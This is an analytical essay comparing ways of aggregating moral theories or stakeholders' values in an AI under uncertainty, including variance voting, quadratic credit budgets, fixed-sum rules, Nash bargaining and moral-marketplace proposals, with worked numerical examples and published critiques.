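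If there is only one situation, α is the standard deviation and the votes are the *z* values of variance voting. If there are several, the theory casts bigger votes where its values are more spread out. A budget for a whole series therefore lets a theory cast small votes on what to have for dinner and bigger ones on a decision with higher stakes under that theory, which normalising over a single menu cannot do.

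The derivation assumes a fixed sequence of situations. Ecoffet and Lehman call this a strong simplification, since an agent's actions normally affect which situations it faces next.

For yes-or-no issues, this gives the same truthful ballot as before. A designer who knows the intensities can get the same result without a ballot by dividing each system's intensities by the length of its intensity vector and adding up the results. For *n* such issues, that length is 2√*n* times α. In the example with three favourite projects, every system's vector had length 10, so adding the figures in the table was enough to find the winners.

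Truthful quadratic voting with equal budgets is therefore one of several ways to normalise values. The earlier argument for a quadratic price was that it leads voters to choose votes in proportion to their intensities. That argument doesn't apply when the designer computes the votes, because no voter chooses them, and any limit on the size of a truthful ballot then gives a usable rule. The table shows what four such limits imply for a single decision.

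| Limit on a truthful ballot | Divisor for each theory's values | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared votes, for or against | Standard deviation | Variance voting |
| Sum of votes, for or against | Average distance from the median | None in common use |
| Sum of votes, none of them negative | Sum of the values | Leicht's fixed-sum rule |
| Gap between highest and lowest vote | Best value minus worst value | Lockhart's rule |

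The case for the quadratic version then has to rely on other arguments, such as equal say. Ecoffet and Lehman add that, under certain assumptions, a voter who knows the rules but not the other voters' preferences can't gain by misrepresenting its own.

### The fixed-sum rule

Leicht bases the fixed-sum rule on cumulative voting. If a theory gives option *x* the value *c*ₓ, and *s* is the fixed sum, the normalised value is

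*C*ₓ = *c*ₓ × *s* / (sum of the theory's values).

For example, if a consequentialist theory values four options at 2,000, 13,000, 3,000 and 2,000 units of welfare, scaling these values to sum to 50 gives 5, 32.5, 7.5 and 5.

Computing the weights can preserve differences in stakes that variance voting removes. Leicht compares a world of a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each and a world of a hundred people with 101 units each. Total utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, assigns practically all of a fixed sum of 100 to the larger world. Average utilitarianism assigns 49.75 to the larger world and 50.25 to the smaller one, so the total view wins even at a credence of 1%. Under variance voting, each theory's values for the two worlds would be scaled to +1 and −1, and the theory with more credence would win.

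However, the result depends on where each theory's zero is. Subtracting 100 from both of the average view's values makes them 0 and 1, so all 100 of its points now go to the smaller world. The difference between the worlds hasn't changed, but the theory's influence has grown about two hundredfold. Leicht expects most cardinal theories to have a natural zero, and lets the rest choose whichever zero best expresses their stakes. Leicht thinks this is safe because theories have no tactical motives. But a theory can't choose a zero, so the designer would have to do it without any guidance from the theory.

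The fixed sum also gives theories that strongly prefer one option an advantage over theories that strongly oppose one. Leicht gives an example with two theories, X and Y.

| Option | X | Y | Fixed-sum total | Variance total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 33 | 34 | +0.05 |
| b | 1 | 32 | 33 | −0.03 |
| c | 1 | 32 | 33 | −0.03 |
| d | 97 | 3 | 100 | 0.00 |

At equal credence, the fixed-sum rule chooses d by a wide margin, while variance voting narrowly favors a. X's values are more than three times as spread out as Y's, although both add up to 100. Leicht accepts this because X favors one option in particular, while several are acceptable under Y. If the agent needs a complete ranking, or has to rule out d for other reasons, Y also has much more influence over the remaining options. This is a reasonable view of fairness, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject it, and reading the theories'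 values more carefully would not settle the disagreement.

### Options that nobody would choose

Options that nobody would take can change the result of variance voting. Suppose the restaurant also has a spoiled curry that would make Kira ill. The three welfare theories value it at −20, while No Pork treats it like any other dish without pork, so no theory ranks it above the fresh curry. Adding it to the menu raises the linguine's total from +0.42 to +0.63 and the fresh curry's from −0.07 to +0.72, so Kira now orders the fresh curry. This happens because most of the variance in Human Welfare's values now comes from its opposition to the spoiled dish, which leaves less weight for its preference for clams.

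Ecoffet and Lehman saw the same thing in one of their trolley problems, where adding a catastrophic action that neither theory favoured often changed what the agent did. They considered removing such options before computing the variances, but if a third theory with very little credence favoured the catastrophe, they would have to restore the option. They connect the problem with Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which a deterministic voting method that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship must sometimes let an irrelevant option change the result. Voting has an advantage here, since voters who can choose their votes needn't spend any on an option that has no chance of winning.

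Variance voting can also depend on how someone counts the options. In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, two theories value four options at 18, 16, 6, 0 and at 10, 4, 4, 22. Both sets of values have a variance of 54. If the last option turns out to have two equivalent versions, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so renormalising reduces the second theory's influence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord fix this by giving each option a measure, which is its share of the space of possibilities. When an option splits in two, the two versions share its measure, so the variance stays the same.

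The fix depends on where the measure comes from. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) considers basing the measure on the agent's beliefs, before any evidence came in, about which options would arise. He finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on their past beliefs. He also points out that adding a duplicate option, rather than dividing an existing one, can still change the result.

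MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit they aren't sure how serious it is when removing a losing option changes the winner. One common objection is that this makes tactical voting easier, but they think that objection doesn't apply when the voters are theories.

### Sequences that every theory ranks worse

Gustafsson's main objection concerns decisions made over time. In the example, an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and is about to hear a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. The agent's next options depend on which theory the argument supports.

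| After the argument | Partisan option | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| T1 at 60%, T2 at 40% | T1: 5, T2: 1 | T1: 4, T2: 4 |
| T1 at 40%, T2 at 60% | T1: 1, T2: 5 | T1: 4, T2: 4 |

With only two options, variance voting gives each theory values of +1 and −1, so the more credible theory wins and the agent takes the partisan option in both cases. Before the argument arrives, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under T1, because the argument has a 60% chance of supporting T1 if T1 is true. By symmetry, the plan is also worth 3.4 under T2. Always compromising would be worth 4 under either theory, so the agent's plan is worse under both, and this result doesn't depend on comparing the theories with each other.

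The stakes in this example depend on the argument, which is a little odd. In Gustafsson's more complicated version, a separate chance event determines the stakes, and variance voting still leads to a plan worth 5.3 under each theory when one worth 6 is available.

One reply is to normalise over the whole sequence. Across both rows of the table, the two theories' values are equally spread out, so the original units need no rescaling. In the first row, T1 would gain 1 from the partisan option and T2 would lose 3. Weighted by credence, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is 1.2, so the agent compromises. The divisor α in Ecoffet and Lehman's derivation has the same effect, because it averages over all the situations. But the agent's choice in one row then depends on options in the other row, which it can no longer reach. Gustafsson finds this implausible too, and sees no reason to privilege the start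 of the sequence in later choices.

Gustafsson's argument also applies to credit budgets. If the theories receive credits after the argument and can use them only on the current choice, both spend all their credits and the more credible one wins. If they must divide a budget between the two rows in advance, truthful votes lead to the compromise, but the votes in one row then depend on the stakes in the other. His objection is therefore no reason to prefer voting to computing the weights.

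A designer who computes the weights can avoid both problems by fixing the exchange rates between theories once and never changing them. Gustafsson concedes that adding up values at constant rates, even arbitrary ones, never leads to a plan that every theory ranks below another. He says this may still be the best approach to moral uncertainty. The designer could set the rates using the variance of each theory's values over a broad set of decisions. The designer would still have to choose which decisions to include, but this seems a smaller fault than knowingly following a plan that every theory considers worse than another.

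### When voters report their own values

The case for computing the weights assumes that the designer can learn the values without asking anyone who benefits from the answer. This fails when several parties merge their values into one AI and each describes its own. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that tactical voting is a real problem when the inputs are people's stated preferences.

Normalisation cancels out uniform exaggeration, but a party can still misstate its priorities. Suppose its real intensities on two issues are 4 and 3, which quadratic normalisation turns into 0.8 and 0.6. If the party is sure to win the second issue, it can report 4 and 0 to get a weight of 1 on the first. Under quadratic voting with 100 credits, it would gain in the same way by casting 10 votes on the first issue instead of 8. Every ballot that uses the whole budget corresponds to a report, and every report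 except complete indifference corresponds to such a ballot. So when parties report their own values, normalising by the length of the intensity vector is quadratic voting. By the same reasoning, the fixed-sum rule becomes cumulative voting.

Trained agents raise a similar problem. In Nash voting, the network that votes for a theory learns to act like an agent, though the theory itself isn't one, and Ecoffet and Lehman say the method actively encourages tactical voting. In their version of variance voting, networks only predict each theory's values, and a formula turns the predictions into votes. Training doesn't reward these networks for exaggerating, but their predictions can still be wrong. A standard learning method overestimated some values because it assumed that each theory's preferred action would also be taken at the next step, so Ecoffet and Lehman had to use a different method.

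Someone also has to write down what each theory values. If that person supports one of the theories, they have a motive to exaggerate, even though the theory itself does not.

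## The case for bargaining or dividing the resources

Value systems can also settle disagreements by making deals. One system gives way on a decision it cares little about, and another gives way in return on a decision that matters more to the first. Nobody has to set how much of a budget each vote uses or rescale anyone's values beforehand, because what a system is willing to give up shows how strongly it cares. The published designs differ mainly in what each system starts with, which may be votes in a lottery, a claim to some default outcome, or a share of the agent's money and time.

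### Negotiating before a lottery

Newberry and Ord favour a version of the moral parliament that uses proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before the vote, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. With 100 delegates, each vote changes an option's chance of winning by one percentage point, so even a large majority can gain from a deal with a small minority.

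Kira's dinner shows how such a deal might work. In the illustrative figures used earlier, No Pork rates the clams and the curry equally, and Human Welfare gains more from having clams instead of curry than from having pie instead of clams. Suppose the 20 No Pork delegates initially support the curry. They lose nothing by switching to the clams, so they can offer to do so if 30 of the Human Welfare delegates switch from the pie to the clams.

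| | Votes for pie, clams, curry | Human Welfare expects | Vertebrate Welfare expects | Animal Welfare expects | No Pork expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 40, 30, 30 | 1.8 | −7.4 | −14 | −8 |
| After the deal | 10, 80, 10 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −18 | −2 |

Both parties to the deal gain, but Animal Welfare, which had no part in it, loses. Agreement on curry, the option Newberry and Ord expect to win, would be harder to reach. Human Welfare would get 0 if curry were certain and 1.8 from the lottery, so its delegates would accept curry only in exchange for votes on another motion.

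A lottery can also pick an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord, like Bostrom, therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. In this example, that option is the clams. Real legislators would soon notice, but a designer can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know. That stipulation is harder to defend when the delegates represent actual parties who have merged their values into one AI and can read its rules. The false belief also helps only if there is a deal for the delegates to find.

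### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and keep the bargaining. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Let *u*ᵢ(*a*) be the value of option *a* under theory *i*, *d*ᵢ the value of the disagreement point under that theory, and *p*ᵢ the agent's credence in it. Among the options that leave no theory worse off than disagreement would, the agent picks the one with the largest value of

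(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ(*a*) − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ.

The options include lotteries, and each theory values a lottery at its expected value. If all of one theory's values become ten times larger, the product also becomes ten times larger for every option, so the choice stays the same. The method therefore does not require comparing values across theories, and a theory gains no extra influence by assigning enormous values.

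Multiplying gains also favours sharing them evenly. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare an option that gives two equally weighted bargainers a gain of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. The products are 16 and 12, so the even split wins, although both options total 8.

Nash proved that, when the parties have equal weights, his solution is the only one that meets four conditions: rescaling a party's values makes no difference, no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the rest, parties in identical positions get identical results, and removing an option that wasn't chosen doesn't change the choice. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, the last condition prevents the problem that the spoiled curry caused for variance voting only if the extra option leaves the disagreement point unchanged.

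Their example of Jenny shows the role of intensity. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, under which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, under which the killing matters most.

| Package | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
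|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the disagreement point is −10 for each theory, the second package gives both a gain of 19, while the first and last give one of them no gain. Jenny therefore lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. Each theory gives up 1 unit on the issue it cares less about and gets 19 on the other. If Jenny instead bargains over each choice separately, the theories have nothing else to trade, so intensity doesn't count, as in the parliament. The Nash solution is then to toss a coin both times, which has an expected value of 0 for both theories.

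### The three projects as a bargain

In the earlier example with three favourite projects, A had intensities of (9, −3, −3, −1), B and C had matching ones, and quadratic votes passed the first three proposals. Suppose that all four proposals fail without an agreement, so the disagreement point is 0 for every system. The weights are equal, so the exponents make no difference. Passing the three projects gives each system a gain of 3, and the product of the gains is 27. Passing the fourth proposal as well reduces each gain to 2 and the product to 8. Every other package gives at least one system a loss, except passing nothing, which gives every system 0. No lottery improves on 27, because the three systems' values never add up to more than 9, and the product of three gains with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

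In the other version of the example, A's intensities were (7, −5, −5, −1). For every package, the three values add up to less than zero, so someone would lose and no deal is possible. Bargaining again gives the same result as quadratic voting, but a different disagreement point can change this completely.

| What happens without an agreement | Bargain when projects are worth 9 | Bargain when projects are worth 7 |
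|---|---|---|
| All proposals fail | 3 each | 0 each |
| One system, drawn at random, decides everything | 3 each | 0 each |
| A's project goes ahead alone | A gets 9, B and C get −3 | A gets 7, B and C get −5 |
| (Quadratic credits, truthful votes) | 3 each | 0 each |

In the third row, A already has its best possible outcome, so no offer from the others will change its position. Quadratic voting produces the same outcome whichever default applies.

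Quadratic voting and Nash bargaining can also disagree when the default is neutral. Suppose A and B each gain 1 from either of two proposals, and C loses 1 from each. Under quadratic voting with equal budgets, both proposals pass by two to one. Under Nash bargaining, if the default is that both fail, C has no reason to agree to either, and neither passes. If votes are truthful, quadratic voting selects the package with the highest sum of normalised values, which can leave one system badly off. Nash bargaining never leaves a system below its disagreement point, but this gives every system a veto when the default is no action.

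### Dividing the resources first

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant propose a Moral Marketplace Theory, in which each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is the outcome if every representative spends its share as its theory recommends. From there, representatives make any deals that benefit them all. Plant (2022) proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Wheeling and dealing*.

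Their main motive is the common intuition that someone torn between two causes should give to both. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory that ranks a dollar for deworming pills five times as highly as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory that says the reverse. If she gives *d*% of her money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*,

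which is highest when deworming gets everything. In the marketplace, the representatives have nothing to trade, so Jane gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

Simple division goes wrong when the theories work against each other. In another of their examples, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which favours a contraception programme. Both see some value in malaria nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two theories' values are

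10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*.

Without a deal, *f* and *c* are both one half, the programmes cancel out, and each theory gets 0. Multiplying the two expressions gives the Nash product, 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)². It is largest when all the money buys malaria nets, which gives each theory 3. Each representative gives up a cause it values at 10 per unit for one it values at 3, because the other does the same.

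Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* extends the trading over time. A decision-maker has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and another 100 to spend later on E or F. Two equally credible theories value the total spending at 10*d* + 2*e* + *f* and *d* + 2*e* + 10*f*. If each theory spends its own half as it likes, they buy 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, which both value at 750. If they instead trade, so that the first theory spends all 100 units on D now and the second spends all 100 on F later, both value the result at 1,100. Lloyd describes this as one theory selling the other the right to make the first choice.

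Lloyd also rejects the Nash formula, partly because it gives less to risk-averse theories. Suppose a theory with 60% credence is risk-averse about funding for its cause, valuing a share *h* of the money at √*h*, and its rival is risk-neutral. If a random draw decides who controls everything when they disagree, the Nash solution gives the risk-averse theory only about half the money. Lloyd instead uses a rule that compares rankings. For each acceptable deal, it finds the fraction of acceptable deals that each party ranks no higher than that one, then picks the deal whose lowest fraction is highest. The Nash method requires theories to value a gamble at its expected value, but this rule also works for theories that don't.

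The Moral Parliament Tool from Rethink Priorities offers a simpler marketplace, in which each delegate allocates its share of a charitable budget and the program adds up the allocations. The tool's Nash bargaining option gives a different result only if the delegates can find a deal that improves on these separate allocations, which happens fairly rarely. Suppose two worldviews have $100 each and no interest in each other's favourite project. Putting all $200 into a third project helps both only if each rates it more than half as highly as its favourite, and Rethink Priorities expects few projects to meet that condition when the worldviews are very different.

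### Choosing the default, and threatening to use it

When a trade union bargains with an employer, the disagreement point is what would actually happen if they failed to agree, such as a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no equivalent fact for moral theories, because bargaining between theories is only a metaphor. They consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, giving control to a theory chosen at random, and doing nothing, and suggest choosing whichever gives sensible advice.

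The choice of disagreement point can bring back fanaticism. Suppose a theory with 99% credence values two options at 1 and 0, and a theory with 1% credence values them at 0 and 1. If the first theory values disagreement at −1,000 and the second values it at −0.1, the credence-weighted Nash product is about 913 for the first option and 934 for the second. The agent therefore picks the option that the 1% theory ranks higher. The 99% theory gains about 1,000 over disagreement under either option, while the 1% theory's gain rises from 0.1 under the first option to 1.1 under the second.

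Lloyd replies that property rights make the choice of default less arbitrary, since it follows from the idea that each theory is entitled to a fair share. This is a good reply when the question is how to spend money. But it still relies on a judgement about what counts as a share, and a designer who starts from a different idea of fairness will get a different default.

A system could also gain by making disagreement worse for the others. Suppose two systems each own half of a budget of 100 and value every unit spent on their own cause at 1. The first could spend its 50 on a project that does nothing for it but reduces the second system's value by 2 per unit spent. If it can commit to doing so unless they reach a deal, disagreement is worth 0 to the first system and 50 − 100 = −50 to the second. When the first gets *x* units of the budget, the Nash product is *x*(150 − *x*), which is largest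 at *x* = 75. The threat therefore raises the first system's share from half to three quarters without being carried out.

Rethink Priorities asks whether worldviews should be free to extort one another, and how a designer could formally prevent it. The marketplace rule already prevents some extortion, because its default is what each theory actually recommends, and no theory recommends a project that is worthless by its own standard. But a theory that sincerely recommends something harmful by another theory's standard has the same leverage without making a threat. And when real parties negotiate over a shared AI, the default includes whatever they could do to one another outside the agreement, which the AI's designer may be unable to change.

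### Decisions that cannot be divided

A single irreversible policy is harder to split than money. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals its credence. The winner makes the decision, but the theories can make deals before the draw. In their example, someone can block one of two flooding mineshafts to save either the giraffes in one or the canaries in the other. Two theories are equally credible. The first values saving the giraffes at 10 and the canaries at 20, while the second values them at 10 and 5. A draw is therefore worth 15 to the first theory and 7.5 to the second. Leaving both shafts open saves some of each species, which is worth 16 to the first and 8 to the second, so they agree to do that instead of holding the draw.

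Often no such compromise exists. If someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that they shouldn't, the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to take the option most likely to win the lottery, so the man is not pushed. This removes the gamble, but the favoured side then wins however much more is at stake for the other.

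The Nash solution can prefer a lottery to every outcome the lottery could produce. Suppose two outcomes are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to two equally weighted parties, with disagreement at (0, 0). Each outcome has a product of 0, while a coin toss between them has a product of 0.25, so the solution picks the coin toss. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) treats this as a failure of rationality, since a rational decision-maker would randomise only between outcomes it was indifferent between. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that neither the Nash solution nor its best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, is consistent with rationality. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related worry about charitable giving, where the Nash method can be indifferent between splitting a donation and tossing a weighted coin to decide where all of it goes. They doubt that people who like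 to split would be just as happy with the coin.

The obvious remedy is to bundle the indivisible decision with others, as Jenny did, so that the losing side gets something in return. The result then depends on the bundle's size, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a bundle should contain all the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, but nobody can settle a lifetime of choices at once. This limit is reasonable for a person, though an AI that can plan much further ahead would face much larger bundles.

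Bundling also fails if the decision removes the means of compensation. When an AI builds a successor that leaves out some of its value systems, those systems can't enforce promises about what the successor will do. They would need a guarantee the remaining systems couldn't revoke.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of the problem of small worlds and the way the Nash method treats risk. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that by 2024 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt no longer considered bargaining clearly inferior.

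### Credits as a restricted kind of trade

A credit budget can produce some of the same trades without negotiation. In Lloyd's example, the first theory gains 8 per unit if the early money buys D instead of E, and loses 1 per unit if the later money buys F instead of E. The second theory loses 1 per unit on the early decision and gains 8 on the later one. If each theory has 65 credits for the two decisions, its truthful votes match these numbers, since 8² + 1² = 65. D and F then each win by 7 votes, and both theories get the same 1,100 as under Lloyd's contract.

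Each theory has exchanged influence on one issue for influence on another, at a rate set by the quadratic price. If the first theory cast 7 votes on its main issue instead of 8, it would free 15 credits, enough to raise its votes on the other issue from 1 to 4. The exchange is with the voting system as a whole, so it doesn't require a partner seeking the opposite trade.

A credit vote takes much less work than bargaining. With ten value systems and twenty issues, it needs 200 numbers and some addition, while bargainers have over a million packages to consider and 45 pairs of systems that might make side deals. The credit vote also needs no disagreement point, and no one has to enforce promises, because a system that gives way early has more credits left for later issues. Lloyd, by contrast, has to assume that the theories expect future contracts to be honoured.

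But people can vote only on options that someone has proposed. In Jane's case, a vote between fertility and contraception would never lead to malaria nets unless someone added them to the ballot. Voters also can't use credits to make one concession conditional on another, or on whether some event occurs. Rethink Priorities suspects that wagers on uncertain events, such as one worldview insuring another against a bad future, may be among the most common moral bargains.

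Under a vote budget without negotiation, a system that concedes an issue is guaranteed nothing in return. It may save its credits for the issue it cares about most and still be outvoted there, whereas an enforceable deal would have secured the result. That risk may be worth taking to avoid bargaining over a long series of ordinary decisions, but an enforceable deal is much safer for a decision that a system could never recover from losing, if the others have any reason to offer one.

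## Whether an equal budget measures how much a system cares

In the earlier examples where credits worked well, the squares of each value system's intensities added up to the same total. Suppose instead that the systems share a scale and everything matters ten times as much to A. In the version where all the projects should fail, A's intensities would change from (7, −5, −5, −1) to (70, −50, −50, −10). A would now gain 70 from its own project, while B and C would lose only 5 each, so the project ought to pass. But A's ballot stays the same, and the project still fails by 10 votes to 7.

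A truthful ballot shows how much a system cares about each issue relative to the others. A's ballot shows that A cares 1.4 times as much about issue 1 as about issue 2, but not whether A cares more than B does.

### What an equal budget holds equal

The table compares three systems with 100 credits each. Each divides its concern equally over a different number of issues.

| Equal concerns | Votes on each, quadratic price | Total votes, quadratic price | Votes on each, linear price |
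|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 4 |

Under quadratic voting, a system with many concerns casts more votes in total than one with few, but has less influence on any one issue. If credits converted to votes linearly, every system would cast 100 votes. If every system had one vote per issue, all would have the same influence on each issue. All three rules treat the systems equally in some respect, so "equal say" could describe any of them.

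Suppose again that a common scale exists, and that the system with one concern opposes the system with 25 on an issue they share. The quadratic version gives the single-concern system five times as many votes on that issue, which is right only if the issue matters exactly five times as much to it. If the issue matters equally to both, they should have equal votes. If they have the same total at stake, the issue matters 25 times as much to the single-concern system, so five times as many votes is too few.

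In general, equal budgets give each system the right number of votes only if all the intensity vectors have the same length. Casella and Sanchez derive this condition in an appendix to their study of California voters. They suggest that the lengths may be similar when there are very many issues. For example, if each voter's intensities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the lengths typically vary by more than 20% of the average with four issues, but by less than 5% with a hundred.

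That argument is reasonable for voters whose intensities come from the same distribution. It doesn't help with value systems if one of them assigns more importance to everything, because a longer list doesn't reduce that difference. If intensities could be measured on a common scale, the designer could correct for the difference by making each system's budget proportional to the squared length of its intensity vector. A system with ten times as much at stake would then need a hundred times the credits.

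### Equality as a default

Without a common scale, the designer has no such correction to make. The best defence of equal budgets is then that giving one system more credits would favour it for no reason. The weights already account for each theory's credence or each party's agreed share, and if the designer asked parties for their total stakes, they could exaggerate.

Equal budgets treat the decisions as common property, a little like the contents of a house that two sisters inherit together. One sister may love the furniture far more than the other does, but this doesn't entitle her to more than half of it. They can still divide things so that each gets what she likes best. I think equal budgets are a good default for parties who have agreed to share an AI.

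An equal budget is a worse default for moral theories that already share a unit. Human Welfare and Animal Welfare, two of the theories in Kira's dinner, both measure welfare and disagree only about whose welfare counts. Suppose they have equal credence and 100 credits each. A ban on battery cages would raise hens' welfare by 60 units and lower people's by 3, so it is worth −3 under Human Welfare and +57 under Animal Welfare. Ten other proposals would each raise animals' welfare by 60 and not affect people.

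Human Welfare has only one concern, so it casts 10 votes against the ban. Animal Welfare has to spread its credits over eleven proposals, so it casts 2.9 votes for the ban and 3.0 for each of the other ten. The ban fails, even though its expected choiceworthiness is 0.5 × 57 − 0.5 × 3 = +27.

The obvious fix is to group theories that share a unit, add up their values within each group, and give each group one combined budget. Credits would then settle only the disagreements between groups. This seems right to me, but someone would have to decide before the vote which theories can be compared, and a budget was attractive partly because it avoided those decisions.

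### How the list of issues changes the result

The number of votes a system casts on one issue depends on the other issues on the list. Suppose A and B have 100 credits each and face two issues. A's intensities are 4 and 3, so it casts 8 votes for the first proposal and 6 for the second. B's are −3 and 4, so it casts 6 votes against the first proposal and 8 for the second. The first proposal passes by 8 to 6. The table shows the vote on the first proposal after the designer adds a third issue, with an intensity of 12 for A and 0 for B.

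| Issues on the list | A's votes for proposal 1 | B's votes against | Proposal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues 1 and 2 | 8.0 | 6.0 | Passes |
| Issue 3 added | 3.1 | 6.0 | Fails |
| Issue 3 divided into 16 equal parts | 6.9 | 6.0 | Passes |
| Issue 3 decided twice, with full stakes each time | 2.3 | 6.0 | Fails |

Each system's view of proposal 1 is the same in every row. Adding issue 3 draws most of A's credits away from the other two. Dividing issue 3 into 16 parts returns many of those credits, because the squares of 16 intensities of 0.75 add up to 9, while the square of the undivided intensity, 12, is 144. Duplicating issue 3 draws even more credits away if the full stakes arise each time, as they might with a decision that recurs every year.

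A designer can cancel the effect of splitting an issue by requiring fewer credits for votes on each part. If an issue is split into 16 equal parts, votes on each part should take one sixteenth of the usual number of credits. A truthful system then casts as many votes on each part as it would have cast on the whole issue, and spends the same number of credits in total. In the example, A would be back to 3.1 votes on proposal 1. But this works only if all the systems agree that the parts are equally important. Under one theory a bill's sixteen clauses may be a single issue, while under another only clause 9 matters.

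Changing how much of the budget each vote uses cannot show whether issue 3 belonged on the list. In their survey, Casella and Sanchez note that intensities are relative to the four initiatives they included. A designer can reduce the problem by fixing a long and varied list before anyone knows how the participants will vote, which would also make it harder for a rival to set the agenda to its own advantage.

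The calculation also assumes that the issues are independent. A system may want one bridge over a river and have little use for a second. How much it cares about the second bridge then depends on whether the first is approved, but a ballot allows only one number per issue.

### Prohibitions, rankings and near-indifference

Some moral theories forbid an act whatever the consequences. If avoiding a lie takes priority over every ordinary concern, the theory spends all 100 credits against the lie, which buy 10 votes. If avoiding the lie were only a thousand times as important as one other issue, the ballot would be almost the same, with 9.999995 votes against the lie and 0.01 on the other issue.

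This helps limit fanaticism, but it turns a prohibition into a strong preference. If four systems of equal weight each spend 9 credits on the other side, they cast 12 votes in total, so the lie goes ahead. A designer could instead enforce prohibitions outside the budget, but then a theory with 1% credence could veto anything it forbids.

Prohibitions cause another problem when decisions come up one at a time. As long as a later issue might involve a lie, a theory that prohibits lying will save its credits for that issue rather than spend them on ordinary ones, so it may finish the series without voting at all.

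A theory that only ranks issues doesn't provide the ratios that a quadratic ballot needs. For three issues, a designer might use scores of 3, 2 and 1, similar to the Borda count, or 4, 2 and 1.

| Scores | Votes on issue 1 | Votes on issue 2 | Votes on issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

If an opponent casts 5 votes on issue 2, the theory wins that issue with the first set of scores and loses it with the second, even though both sets fit its ranking equally well. A linear budget suits such a theory better, because a ranking is enough to identify the one issue that should get all the credits.

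Conversely, an equal budget gives too much influence to a system that is indifferent to nearly everything. In the cage example, Human Welfare spent its whole budget on a loss of 3 units because it had no other use for the credits. It would have cast the same 10 votes over a loss of 0.003, but none over a loss of exactly zero. This jump from no influence to full influence is hard to defend. It is less likely to matter over a longer series of decisions, since most systems will eventually face something they care about more.

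### Whether intensity should count at all

The argument so far depends on the assumption that voters who care more about an issue should have more influence on it. Equal credits remove the influence of wealth. They also meet a plausible standard of legitimacy, that everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence shared decisions. A voter who casts 2 votes on an issue could have cast 10, so they have little ground for complaint if someone who cast 10 outvotes them.

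Jeffers (2022), in *Impartiality and democracy*, accepts that credit systems avoid the usual objections to selling votes, but argues that they give too much influence to interested voters. The example is a referendum on taxing electronic cigarettes, held alongside nine others. Smokers, tobacco sellers, doctors and the parents of teenagers have strong reasons to spend credits on it. Most other people have an opinion but no stake, so they spend their credits elsewhere, and the decision loses their more impartial judgement.

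Jeffers thinks this does damage in three ways. Policies that harm many people a little become easier to pass. Children, foreigners, animals and future generations can't vote, so they depend on appeals to disinterested voters, who now have less influence. And people who draft proposals have less reason to moderate them, since they mainly need support from voters with a stake in the outcome.

However, Jeffers's objection applies with much less force to quadratic voting, because the example assumes a linear price, at which every credit has the same effect. Suppose a disinterested voter cares three times as much about each of the other nine issues as about the tax. With 100 credits at the quadratic price, they cast 1.1 votes on the tax. A voter who cares nine times as much about the tax as about each other issue casts 9.5 votes on it. Nine disinterested voters can therefore outvote one interested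 voter. At a linear price, no number of them could, because they would all spend their credits on other issues.

The objection also applies differently to moral theories. A tobacco company may exaggerate the benefits of smoking because it profits from smoking, but the importance a moral theory gives an issue is part of the view that the agent finds credible, and no separate private interest distorts it. The worry about those without a vote still applies, since no credits are spent on behalf of beings that don't count under any of the theories. Jeffers accepts that groups with committed advocates might do better under credits, and mentions animals as a possible case. The objection applies in full to parties who bring their own interests to a shared AI.

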